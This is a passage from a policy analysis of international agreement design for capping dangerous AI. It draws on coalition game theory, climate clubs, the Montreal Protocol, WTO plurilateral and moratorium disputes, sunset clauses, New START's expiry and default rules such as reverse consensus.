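If all forty states acted together, they would gain 1,500 in total. The stable coalition of three produces a total gain of 112.5, almost all of which goes to the 37 outsiders. Raising the cost, c, makes the stable coalition larger but less useful. If c were 38.5, the coalition would have 39 members, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that large voluntary coalitions hold together mainly when there is little to gain from them.

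Whether a coalition holds together depends on what the other members do when one leaves. Chander and Tulkens assumed in 1997 that the whole coalition would break up, in which case nobody has a reason to leave. But if one member left a coalition of thirty, the others would hurt themselves by disbanding, so their threat to do so is hard to believe.

A cap on dangerous AI systems creates different incentives, because no state can break it and still be protected by it. Suppose each capable state gains 5 if all of them observe the cap and nothing otherwise, and loses 2 by observing it. A state that complies along with the others gets 3. A state that breaks the cap loses the protection and gets only its gain from being ahead in AI, which we can call A. The state complies if A is less than 3 and cheats if A is more.

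Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about the size of A. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military and economic power will estimate that A is high. One that expects an uncontrolled system to harm its owner as well will estimate that A is low, possibly below zero. Even this second government would hesitate to stop first, because a state that complies while another cheats loses 2 and gains nothing. It would want inspections before it agreed to stop, and the first government would also need a penalty or a better offer.

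### What a penalty on outsiders changes

A club rewards its members or penalizes outsiders so that states have a reason to join and stay. In the forty-state example, a member that leaves a large coalition saves 2.5 and loses 1, so it gains 1.5. If the others could impose a penalty of more than 1.5 on any state outside, all forty would prefer to be members. In the AI example, the penalty would have to be more than 1 for a state with an A of 4 to prefer membership.

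The size of a real penalty usually depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost each outsider 0.1. A state that left a club of ten would face a penalty of 0.9 from the other nine, too little to make it stay. A state that left a club of seventeen would face a penalty of 1.6, so it would stay, and outsiders would gain by joining. The same rules could therefore produce a club of three or a club of forty, depending on whether enough states started together.

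William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each product, which would be harder to calculate and affect too small a share of most countries' exports to change their decisions.

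Nordhaus modelled fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a large coalition, because staying out saved the regions more than the tariff cost them. It would be similarly difficult to persuade any government that expected AI to transform its economy to accept a demanding cap on AI.

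Nobody has tested the full design. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022, but without a common carbon price or a tariff. Nordhaus assumed that governments would change trade law to permit the penalty and forbid retaliation, but a single WTO member could block such an amendment. His model leaves out how China or the United States would respond to a tariff it considered illegitimate, which is probably the largest uncertainty in applying the idea to AI.

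### The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol offers some evidence. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing CFCs and other controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided this was impractical.

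The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until it had been ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered. Its members therefore controlled a large market from the start, so its trade restrictions were not a penalty imposed by only a few states. The restrictions also made economic sense for members, because they stopped factories from moving abroad and selling the same chemicals back to them.

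South Korea, which exported many of the affected products, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, so the parties rarely had to use the restrictions. Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit. But China and India joined only after richer countries promised the fund for substitutes, which were also becoming cheaper. The trade restrictions probably worked as well as they did because governments could avoid them at a modest cost.

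The protocol also exempted a non-party from the restrictions if the parties found that it was meeting the limits. A government could therefore avoid the penalty by complying, even if it never joined.

### Two coalitions inside the WTO

WTO members have recently tried to build two coalitions that would not penalize outsiders. Both faced an obstacle because additions to the WTO rulebook require consensus.

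The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement commits governments to publish their rules on foreign investment and to simplify approvals. Jose, in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*, explains that it does not open markets, protect investors or let them sue governments. Seventy WTO members began work on it in 2017 and completed the text in 2023. Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026), in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, report that 94 of its 131 participants are developing countries. This wide participation fits the model, since a country that simplifies its own procedures gets most of the benefit itself, so b may well exceed c.

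India, Turkey and South Africa at first blocked the agreement together. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, and Turkey's minister dropped Turkey's in the opening session at Yaoundé in March 2026, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. India was then the only country still objecting. Its trade minister, Piyush Goyal, wrote that India "showed the courage to stand alone", Kanth reports.

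India argues that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate, partly because members earlier decided not to negotiate on it. It also fears that plurilateral deals will distract from farming and development. *After Yaoundé* (2026), from the German development research institute IDOS, rejects these explanations and attributes India's refusal to power politics, noting that India negotiates similar rules in bilateral agreements. Sauvant and Aggarwal take the objection of principle more seriously, and suggest that India could lift its veto in return for a declaration that the agreement sets no precedent and leaves non-participants' rights unchanged.

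According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute critical of the digital trade rules, India indicated on 27 March that it would not block a two-year extension of the moratorium on e-commerce duties if members kept the investment agreement out of the rulebook. This suggests that India objected strongly to the agreement but was willing to bargain over it.

Support among the 131 participants is also weaker than it appears. Forty of them belong to the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group, which wrote in an October 2026 paper that plurilateral talks must stay within the WTO's mandate and are not a substitute for the WTO's normal procedures. Trade β Blog observes that much of the paper could have come from India. Third World Resurgence reports that the participants promised in Yaoundé to "explore practical pathways" to putting the agreement into effect, and they have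 informally considered copying what the e-commerce group did.

### How the e-commerce group left the rulebook behind

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce covers matters such as electronic signatures, spam and consumer protection, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. Ninety-one WTO members took part in the talks. When supporters asked to add the text to the WTO rulebook in February 2025, seven members objected or had reservations, according to IISD's *Digital trade and the WTO state of play ahead of MC14* (2025). A second attempt in December also failed.

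On 28 March 2026, supporters of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce announced that they would put it into effect among themselves while still seeking to add it to the WTO rulebook. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) press release counts 66 members, which account for about 70% of world trade. Other documents give 67 because they count the EU as well as its 27 member states. The group includes China, Japan, Britain and Canada. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* notes that the United States, Brazil and India are outside it. Six governments that had supported the text, including Saudi Arabia and Kenya, did not join the March announcement, though Chile, one of the six, has since said it will join.

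The group had to replace several things that the WTO would have provided. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) replaces the Dispute Settlement Body with a committee of the parties and has arbitrators hear appeals, so a losing government cannot stop a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives doubts that disputes will have an effective remedy. The text sets out a procedure in some detail, but it appears to let a winning government suspend only benefits under this agreement. If so, a government could ignore a ruling without risking higher tariffs on its cars or wheat.

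The Agreement on Electronic Commerce takes effect once 45 members have accepted it. An acceptance by the EU counts as 27, so only eighteen others are needed if the EU accepts. Without the EU, the 39 other original participants cannot reach 45 even if all of them accept. The group avoided India's veto but in practice gave the EU one, at least until more states join. The European Commission proposed on 13 July, in *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), that EU governments approve the agreement, which also needs the European Parliament's consent. Switzerland's Federal Council is consulting the public on it until 28 January 2027. In June the group's organisers called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for the 45 acceptances, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

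The group also kept a consensus rule for amendments. Its committee can propose one only if no party objects, and most amendments would then bind only the parties that accept them. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that this makes the ban on duties permanent in practice, although the parties may review it after five years.

Outsiders have challenged the group's use of WTO staff. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives and records acceptances. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan asked in July what authority she had to do this for an agreement members had not adopted, and that the United States and Brazil shared their concern. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO’s institutional sanctity*, argues that Okonjo-Iweala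 breached her mandate by committing the organisation's resources. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed it and WTO rules did not forbid it. In October the United States repeated its objection and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog.

Chris Southworth of the International Chamber of Commerce's British branch called the Yaoundé conference a "disaster for multilateralism". In GTR's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*, he said there would be no new deals until the WTO reformed, unless governments did what the 66 members of the e-commerce group had done. This is sensible advice for digital trade, because a Japanese exporter can use electronic invoices in Canada whether or not India accepts them. An AI cap does not work piecemeal in this way, because it also depends on how states outside the agreement behave. The e-commerce group is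 a useful precedent for writing rules, lending staff and settling disputes outside a blocked organisation, but it did not need to change India's behaviour.

### What an AI club could offer

*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, notes that small groups such as the G7 and the OECD can often move faster because their members already agree on much. China belongs to neither group. An AI club would need to offer something valuable enough to attract governments that do not already agree, and most proposals rely on access to chips, models or markets.

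Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with one another, and use export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The United States came close to creating part of such a system in January 2025. Its "AI diffusion" rule would have let eighteen allies buy advanced chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and eased the limits for companies that met security standards. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

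Other proposals would share models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", in which governments and companies would jointly develop advanced AI systems and give access to countries that lack them. Access could appeal to governments with no prospect of building their own systems, but its value depends on what they can get elsewhere. If a free Chinese model matches the club's model after seven months, membership gives them only a seven-month lead, plus any training and support that come with it.

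*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using access to markets to enforce AI standards. An international organisation would certify countries that enforce agreed standards on their AI developers. Members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries the chips and other inputs they need to develop it. This design resembles the Montreal Protocol more closely than the other two do, because it restricts both the dangerous product and the means of making it.

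These offers would influence some countries much more than others. A cut-off from advanced chips would stop most governments from training a frontier system. It would hurt China but not stop it, since Chinese companies make their own chips, though fewer and less efficient ones. It would not threaten the United States, which designs the leading chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory withhold machines and components from American companies, but they depend heavily on the United States for their defence. The EU could close its large market to uncertified AI, but the US government would probably respond with tariffs, as it threatened to do over the shipping charge.

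A club is therefore weakest against the United States and China, the two states that an agreement needs most. They would have to restrain each other, and would do so only if each thought racing was more dangerous than stopping. A club could still help by keeping the number of capable states small. Inspections would be much easier if the two had to watch only each other than if they also had to watch thirty other states.

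### A rival bloc

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies use its control of chips to stay ahead in AI, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Critics expect China to respond by building its own bloc. Their concern has some support, since the Chinese government has put more effort into replacing foreign suppliers since the United States began restricting advanced chips in 2022. If China succeeds, the threat to withhold chips will lose its force, and the two blocs will have reason to train larger systems as quickly as they can.

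Supporters can answer that the restrictions have kept China behind, and that a government with a lead has more room to slow down. That may be true for a while, but a lead reduces risk only if the government ahead uses it for safety, and a group of states formed to win the AI race gives its members little reason to do so.

Nuclear export controls suggest that a suppliers' club can include rivals. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries began to coordinate their rules on selling nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were among them because neither wanted more states to have the bomb. An AI club could begin with a similar shared interest, since the United States and China would both lose influence if dozens of governments or private groups could train dangerous systems.

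### Legitimacy among the excluded

The same nuclear group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has grown to 48 members, but it remains unpopular with some of the countries it restricts. India applied to join in 2016, but the group decides by consensus and China has kept India out. A single member can therefore exclude states that had no part in writing the group's rules.

Governments that resent an AI club as a way to keep them poor may host developers who want to avoid its limits, refuse inspectors, or vote against it at the UN. Most developing countries already have no part in the main AI governance initiatives. The African, Caribbean and Pacific paper shows that even participants in a coalition may distrust the method.

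Open membership answers part of the complaint. The e-commerce agreement lets any WTO member join, or attend its committee as an observer, and gives poorer countries more time and technical help. Money would probably matter more, as it did for China and India in the Montreal Protocol. A country with no frontier developers gives up little by accepting a cap on dangerous training, and its acceptance would benefit everyone. It might gladly accept if the club offered computing power for medicine or farming in return.

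### Commercial advantage

Members could also use a club to protect their own companies. A safety standard that only three American developers can afford to meet would keep out competitors whether or not it made AI safer. The US government already combines security and commerce in its chip policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Outsiders will doubt that a restriction exists for safety if a payment can lift it.

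The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives reports that the Trump administration has threatened tariffs to get governments, including Argentina and Malaysia, to promise support for a permanent ban on e-commerce duties, which benefits American technology companies. After the Yaoundé meeting, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, invited all trading partners to join a separate agreement on those duties. Argentina and Malaysia also belong to the group of 66, so the two projects may compete for some of the same members.

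Commercial interest can help a club. Chemical companies that had developed substitutes for CFCs stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, which made their governments more willing to support it. Commercial interest becomes harmful when members keep restricting trade with a country that has met the standard. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant non-parties limited that risk, and independent certification could do the same for AI. The United States would then have to let a certified Chinese laboratory buy advanced chips, which would be difficult to accept. Inspectors could confirm that the laboratory observed the cap on training, but they could not easily stop the Chinese military from using the chips for other purposes.

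## Do sunset clauses help agreements adapt, or only let them lapse?

Governments considering limits on AI cannot know how valuable or dangerous the technology will be in ten years. A sunset clause lets them try a limit for a few years first, but the limit lapses if they cannot agree to renew it.

### The case for a limited term

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos treats a limited term as insurance. Later events can change who gains from a deal, and some states would refuse to sign if they thought they might be stuck with a bad one. She predicts that states will choose a limited term more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is harder. A random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security supported these predictions.

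To see how the insurance works, suppose two states expect a treaty to produce total gains of 10 a year for twenty years. One will get 8 a year and the other 2, but neither knows which. If the treaty lasts the full twenty years, one state gets 160 and the other 40. If it expires after five years, the states can see who gained more and agree to split the gains evenly for the remaining fifteen, though the new talks reduce each state's total by 5. The luckier state then gets 110 and the other 80. The average falls from 100 to 95, but a cautious government may accept that loss to avoid the risk of getting only 40.

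The main historical case in Koremenos's 2001 article is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent. West Germany, Italy and others resisted an unlimited commitment because they did not know how the treaty would affect their nuclear industries and their security. The treaty therefore ran for 25 years from 1970, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it. By 1995 they had seen how it worked, and they made it permanent.

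The typical agreement in the random sample of 234 behind Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) has an end date, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. These limited terms fit poorly with the usual view that states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices. Koremenos (2019) answers that under common conditions the end date makes the promise credible, presumably because a government is more likely to stay in an agreement through a few bad years than through an indefinite number of them.

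These figures show what states choose when they sign, not whether they later renegotiate successfully. The sample also includes many agreements between only two states. Uncertainty is unlikely to be the only influence on what states choose. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions already surrounding a negotiation also matter a good deal.

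### What a renewal date gives a holdout

In the example, the luckier state accepts an even split only because the other can threaten to let the treaty end. With two parties, that threat helps the one that got the worse deal. If forty parties must renew by consensus, any of them can make the same threat, including one that has done well from the treaty and wants something unrelated.

The WTO's moratorium on e-commerce duties, which members adopted in 1998, has a long enough history to test both arguments. Trade ministers declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", such as software downloads. The promise cost governments little because few products were traded digitally at the time. It was also only political. IISD explains that a member could not bring a WTO dispute over a breach, because ministers had made the promise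 outside the WTO's enforceable agreements. *E-Commerce Moratorium at WTO*, by the Indian policy institute RIS, adds that ministers left the decision on extending the moratorium to their next conference, in Seattle in 1999.

The WTO's e-commerce moratorium lapsed twice before 2026. The South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) dates the lapses from 4 December 1999 to 13 November 2001 and from 15 September 2003 to 31 July 2004. Both happened because ministerial conferences, in Seattle and then Cancún, collapsed over other subjects without renewing the moratorium. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *MC14*, counts only the first lapse. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* count none, and say that members had renewed the moratorium at every ministerial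 conference.

The two gaps are easy to overlook because no member imposed duties during either. Ministers also extended the moratorium retrospectively in Doha in 2001, according to IISD.

Renewal became harder as digital trade grew and several developing countries began to see the moratorium as a loss of tariff revenue. The South Centre cites a UN estimate that the loss exceeds $10 billion a year worldwide, 95% of it in developing countries. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block the extension and gave way only in the last days of the conference. That year's text was the first to set an expiry date, under which the moratorium would end on 31 March 2024 unless members extended it.

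In Abu Dhabi in 2024, negotiators agreed to extend the moratorium again with minutes to spare before the closing session. Under the new text, it would expire at the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The text did not mention another renewal. Negotiators had passed over an approach that would have kept the moratorium in place until every member agreed to end it.

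### The offers in Yaoundé

By the time ministers met in Cameroon in March 2026, almost every government was willing to extend the moratorium, but they disagreed about how long the extension should last.

| Member | Opening position | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| United States and co-sponsors | Permanent | To 31 December 2030, with a review after four years |
| Brazil | Until the next conference, about two years | Four years with a mid-term review, according to Reuters; two years in other accounts |
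| Turkey | Two years | Two years |
| India | Let it expire | Four years |

The United States first asked for a permanent moratorium, then for ten years or more, and finally for about four, according to participants cited in *MC14* (Kanth, 2026). On the last day, diplomats drafted a compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer. Brazil responded by proposing four years with a review halfway through, but this did not get enough support, according to a Reuters report published by Zawya. If that account is right, the two sides ended up close on length but still disagreed about how soon members could reopen the question.

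Down To Earth reports that Brazil insisted on linking progress on e-commerce to the farm talks, where it had long clashed with the United States over subsidies and market access. According to Kanth, Turkey also held that any extension beyond two years had to be balanced by results on agriculture and other subjects. A Brazilian diplomat gave Reuters another argument, closer to Koremenos's, that a longer extension would not be prudent because digital trade was changing so fast.

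The United States blamed Brazil and Turkey, while the Brazilian diplomat said that "the U.S. wanted the sky". Delegates from several small countries told Kanth that another two-year extension could have passed quietly if the United States had not raised the stakes. Kanth writes for the Third World Network and relies on unnamed participants, but Down To Earth also reports that the talks stayed blocked because Washington would not accept a short extension.

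Brazil and Turkey formally blocked the longer extension, and the United States rejected the shorter one. Under consensus, the two refusals had the same effect. The United States had the most to gain from the moratorium, but a two-year extension would have meant facing the same demands again in 2028, and USTR said that dozens of countries had already promised separately not to tax American digital transmissions. Brazil wanted concessions in return for its consent, and the United States no longer valued the WTO enough to make them. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told Reuters that in the past the Americans would have "swallowed hard and taken a hit" because they felt responsible for the system.

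The deadlock also ended a second moratorium, which members had usually renewed in the same package. This moratorium barred them from using the WTO's intellectual property rules to challenge a policy that broke no rule but deprived them of an expected benefit. India and other developing countries wanted to keep this protection. The United States considered it harmful but had agreed to extend it for as long as the e-commerce moratorium. When members failed to renew one, both lapsed, as Barloon (2026) confirmed on behalf of the United States in *WTO General Council Meeting*.

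### Has anyone restored it?

Members had not restored the moratorium by October 2026. They came closest in early May, at a meeting of the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences. Turkey announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil still objected, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). The American offer expired when that meeting closed. In September Kanth described Brazil as the only holdout. The October meeting also ended without a decision, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described the moratorium as "currently lapsed".

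Some members have replaced it among themselves. In April, 23 of them, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, agreed not to charge one another e-commerce duties, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). A longer-term version of this provisional pledge followed on 8 May and had 25 co-sponsors by September, counting the EU as one. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce will also ban these duties among a different but overlapping group once it takes effect.

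The lapse has probably done little harm so far, because customs officers have no easy way to tax a download and writing the necessary laws takes time. Because of the sunset clause, governments lost some legal certainty and the WTO lost some prestige. A lapse of even a few months in a frontier AI agreement would do much more harm.

### How quickly the risk adds up

If an agreement has an independent 95% chance of renewal every two years, its chance of surviving thirteen renewals is 0.95^13, or about 51%. It therefore has about a 49% chance of ending within 26 years, even though each renewal would look safe on its own.

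| Chance of each renewal | Survives 26 years if renewed every five years | Survives 26 years if renewed every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 25% |
| 95% | 77% | 51% |
| 99% | 95% | 88% |

Longer terms help if they don't make each renewal less likely. They may, because a party asked to commit for five years has more reason to resist than one asked to commit for two. That is roughly what happened in Yaoundé.

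Renewals are not independent either. A government that accepted the agreement last time will probably accept it again, and this correlation raises the chance of survival. Suppose half of all agreements are uncontroversial and always get renewed, while the other half have a 90% chance each time. An agreement picked at random still has a 95% chance of passing its first renewal, as before, but its chance of passing all thirteen is now 63%. In the extreme case, where the first renewal determines all the later ones, that chance is 95%.

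When members bundle several measures together, one dispute can also end them all, as it did with the two WTO moratoria. A serious crisis between the United States and China could likewise end every AI measure due for renewal that year.

The chance of renewal can also fall over time. If it started at 99% and dropped by one percentage point at each renewal, only 39% of agreements would survive thirteen renewals. The e-commerce moratorium followed this pattern in its later years, as keeping it became more expensive than in 1998, when it cost almost nothing.

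Last-minute bargaining makes objections less dangerous than they look. Suppose some member threatens to block one renewal in five, and negotiators settle three-quarters of those threats with concessions before the deadline. The agreement then has a 95% chance of being renewed each time. But each successful threat teaches other members that threats win concessions. If members began to threaten two renewals in five, and negotiators still settled three-quarters of the threats, the chance of each renewal would fall to 90% and the chance of surviving thirteen renewals to 25%. Both would fall further if the country that usually made the concessions stopped doing so.

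By a rough count, WTO members have missed three of about a dozen deadlines for renewing the moratorium since 1998. Their success rate of about 75% is well below the 95% in the example. But they reinstated the moratorium after the first two lapses, so a lapse need not be permanent if nobody takes advantage of it in the meantime.

### Expiry as a threat in the fisheries agreement

WTO members have also used an end date to put pressure on themselves. Their 2022 agreement on fishing subsidies bans support for illegal fishing and, with some exceptions, for fishing depleted stocks. It leaves out the harder subject of subsidies that help fleets grow too large and catch too much. Under Article 12, if members do not adopt comprehensive rules within four years of the agreement's entry into force, it ends immediately unless the General Council decides otherwise. The agreement entered into force on 15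 September 2025, so the deadline is 15 September 2029.

The threat should work on governments that value the first agreement and are holding up the second, but it has no force against a government that cares about neither. Indonesia, which has the world's second-largest catch, has not ratified the 2022 agreement and argues that the new talks conflict with the law of the sea. The 42 WTO members outside the agreement, including Indonesia, account for almost a fifth of the world's sea catch, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026).

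The talks stopped for about a year and resumed in the autumn of 2026 with brainstorming sessions. Actual negotiations are due to restart in 2027. Okonjo-Iweala has called the 2022 agreement a miracle and asked members for a second one. Down To Earth reports that India wants developing countries to have 25 years to adjust, which suggests that members are still far from agreement.

If the talks fail, members can still decide to keep the first agreement. In practice the General Council takes such decisions by consensus, so a single member could end the agreement by blocking the decision. Members adopted the clause to get better rules, but it has also put the existing rules at risk.

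### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It followed from the sunset clause in the first START treaty, which expired in December 2009. The two governments signed New START four months later, much as Koremenos's argument would predict.

New START took effect in February 2011 with a ten-year term and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it by the full five years in 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades.

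Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant, Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

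Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had said as much in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The United States, Russia and China now plan to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but a plan to talk is far from a limit on warheads.

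New START's end date did not cause the quarrel between the United States and Russia, and a permanent treaty might not have survived that quarrel either. The United States withdrew from permanent arms treaties with Russia in 2002 and 2019. But a government that leaves a permanent treaty has to announce its decision, give notice and take the blame. New START ended without either government having to do any of that. The cap on extensions also made the treaty's limits harder to continue, because even two willing presidents would have needed a new agreement or an informal promise.

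The treaty also limited deployed warheads but not those in storage, so both countries could add weapons fairly quickly once it ended. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, said in July the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. He acknowledged that Washington had not announced a direct increase in its warheads.

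### Preparing for the day a limit on AI ends

A cap on the computing power used in each AI training run would leave a similar reserve, because it would not limit how many chips a developer could own. Finke still recommends a fixed initial period, but warns that developers who expected the cap to lapse could prepare by buying chips, collecting training data and testing new methods in runs below the limit. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre is twelve months, and that one frontier facility took about four. A developer that started building a year before the end date could therefore have a data centre ready when the cap lapsed.

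Suppose a new data centre can reach the legal limit on training computing power in ten days. The day after the limit expires, its owner starts a hundred-day run that uses ten times as much. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that run is worth about 27 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Safety researchers and regulators would have to deal with that jump all at once.

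Stockpiling would also be cheaper for AI developers than for armies, because a developer can rent out its chips or use them to serve customers until the cap ends, while a stored warhead earns nothing. This commercial use means an inspector could not easily tell a data centre built for customers from one built for a huge training run. The main cost of buying early is that chips lose value as better ones appear, so developers would probably buy most of their chips in the last year or two of the cap.

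Those preparations for a lapse could cause one. If China saw American companies building far more capacity than the cap allowed them to use in one run, it might conclude that the United States did not intend to renew, and tell its own companies to build. Powerful companies in both countries would then have plans on hold and a fixed date to lobby around. Finke also expects groups that want to influence the renewal to focus on the end date.

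An approaching end date also weakens compliance, because a state that cheats has less future cooperation to lose. In the three-state example based on Maggi and Morelli's model, an outvoted state could save 4 by cheating but would lose future cooperation worth 7, so it complied. If the arrangement had only a 75% chance of surviving from each decision to the next, that cooperation would be worth about 2.6, and the state would cheat. An AI treaty that nobody expected to be renewed would therefore be least reliable in its last months.

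Governments could reduce this danger by deciding on renewal early, perhaps eighteen months before the end date, while no one had yet built much. But if they decided against it, developers would have eighteen months to prepare, knowing that the cap would end. A gradual ending would be safer. If the limit doubled every six months after expiry instead of disappearing, a developer would have to wait about twenty months before it could legally use ten times as much computing power. The parties would also need to continue inspections well after the cap ended. Otherwise they would be unable to monitor each other's data centres just when each had most reason to fear what the other was training.

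## Can default rules keep an agreement in force?

New START and the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce duties both lapsed because the parties failed to agree on continuing them. When a measure expires by default, any state that wants it to end can withhold consent to its renewal. Drafters can reverse the default so that the measure continues unless the parties agree to end it, which gives the veto to states that want to keep it.

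| Measure | What happens without agreement | Who can bring that about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ruling under the GATT | It has no effect | Any member, including the loser |
| Trade ruling under the WTO | It takes effect | Any member, including the winner |
| New UN sanctions | They do not start | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| UN sanctions on Iran after a "snapback" notice | They return | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
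| EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, 2022–25 | It ends within six months | Any EU government |
| The same freeze since December 2025 | It continues | No single government |

### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Under the GATT, a government with a complaint needed consensus twice, first to set up a panel and then to adopt the panel's ruling. The accused government could block either decision. Governments often let rulings against them pass anyway, but blocked more rulings in the 1980s.

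The WTO reversed the default at both stages. If a complainant's request for a panel appears on the agenda of two meetings, members must set up the panel at the second unless they all agree not to. They must then adopt the panel's ruling within 60 days of its circulation unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply and the winner asks for permission to retaliate, members must grant it unless they all agree to refuse. Members have never unanimously rejected a ruling, because the winner would have to agree.

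The rule covers only some of the steps that a dispute depends on, so the United States could still block Venezuela's complaint and close the Appellate Body.

### How a majority made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reached the end of its 25-year term in 1995. Article X let the parties decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it. The decision needed a majority of all parties, or about 90 votes.

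Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension had 111 sponsors by the end of the conference, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Indonesia and thirteen other countries proposed repeated 25-year periods instead. Malaysia supported that proposal, arguing that it would in effect make the treaty permanent while giving the parties a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear powers' conduct.

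Canada's side could have won a vote, but most governments wanted to avoid one on such an important question. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the package that made this possible, which Indonesia and South Africa did much to shape. It contained several promises:

- The parties would hold a review conference every five years, with three preparatory meetings before each.
- They would complete a nuclear test ban by 1996 and negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.
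- The nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
- The parties would work towards a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then asked governments to agree only that a majority supported indefinite extension. They adopted the extension without a vote. Malaysia immediately said that there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria said it could not support the decision but would not obstruct the majority. Syria said it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty. Under a consensus rule, Syria could have insisted on that condition, which nobody at the conference could meet.

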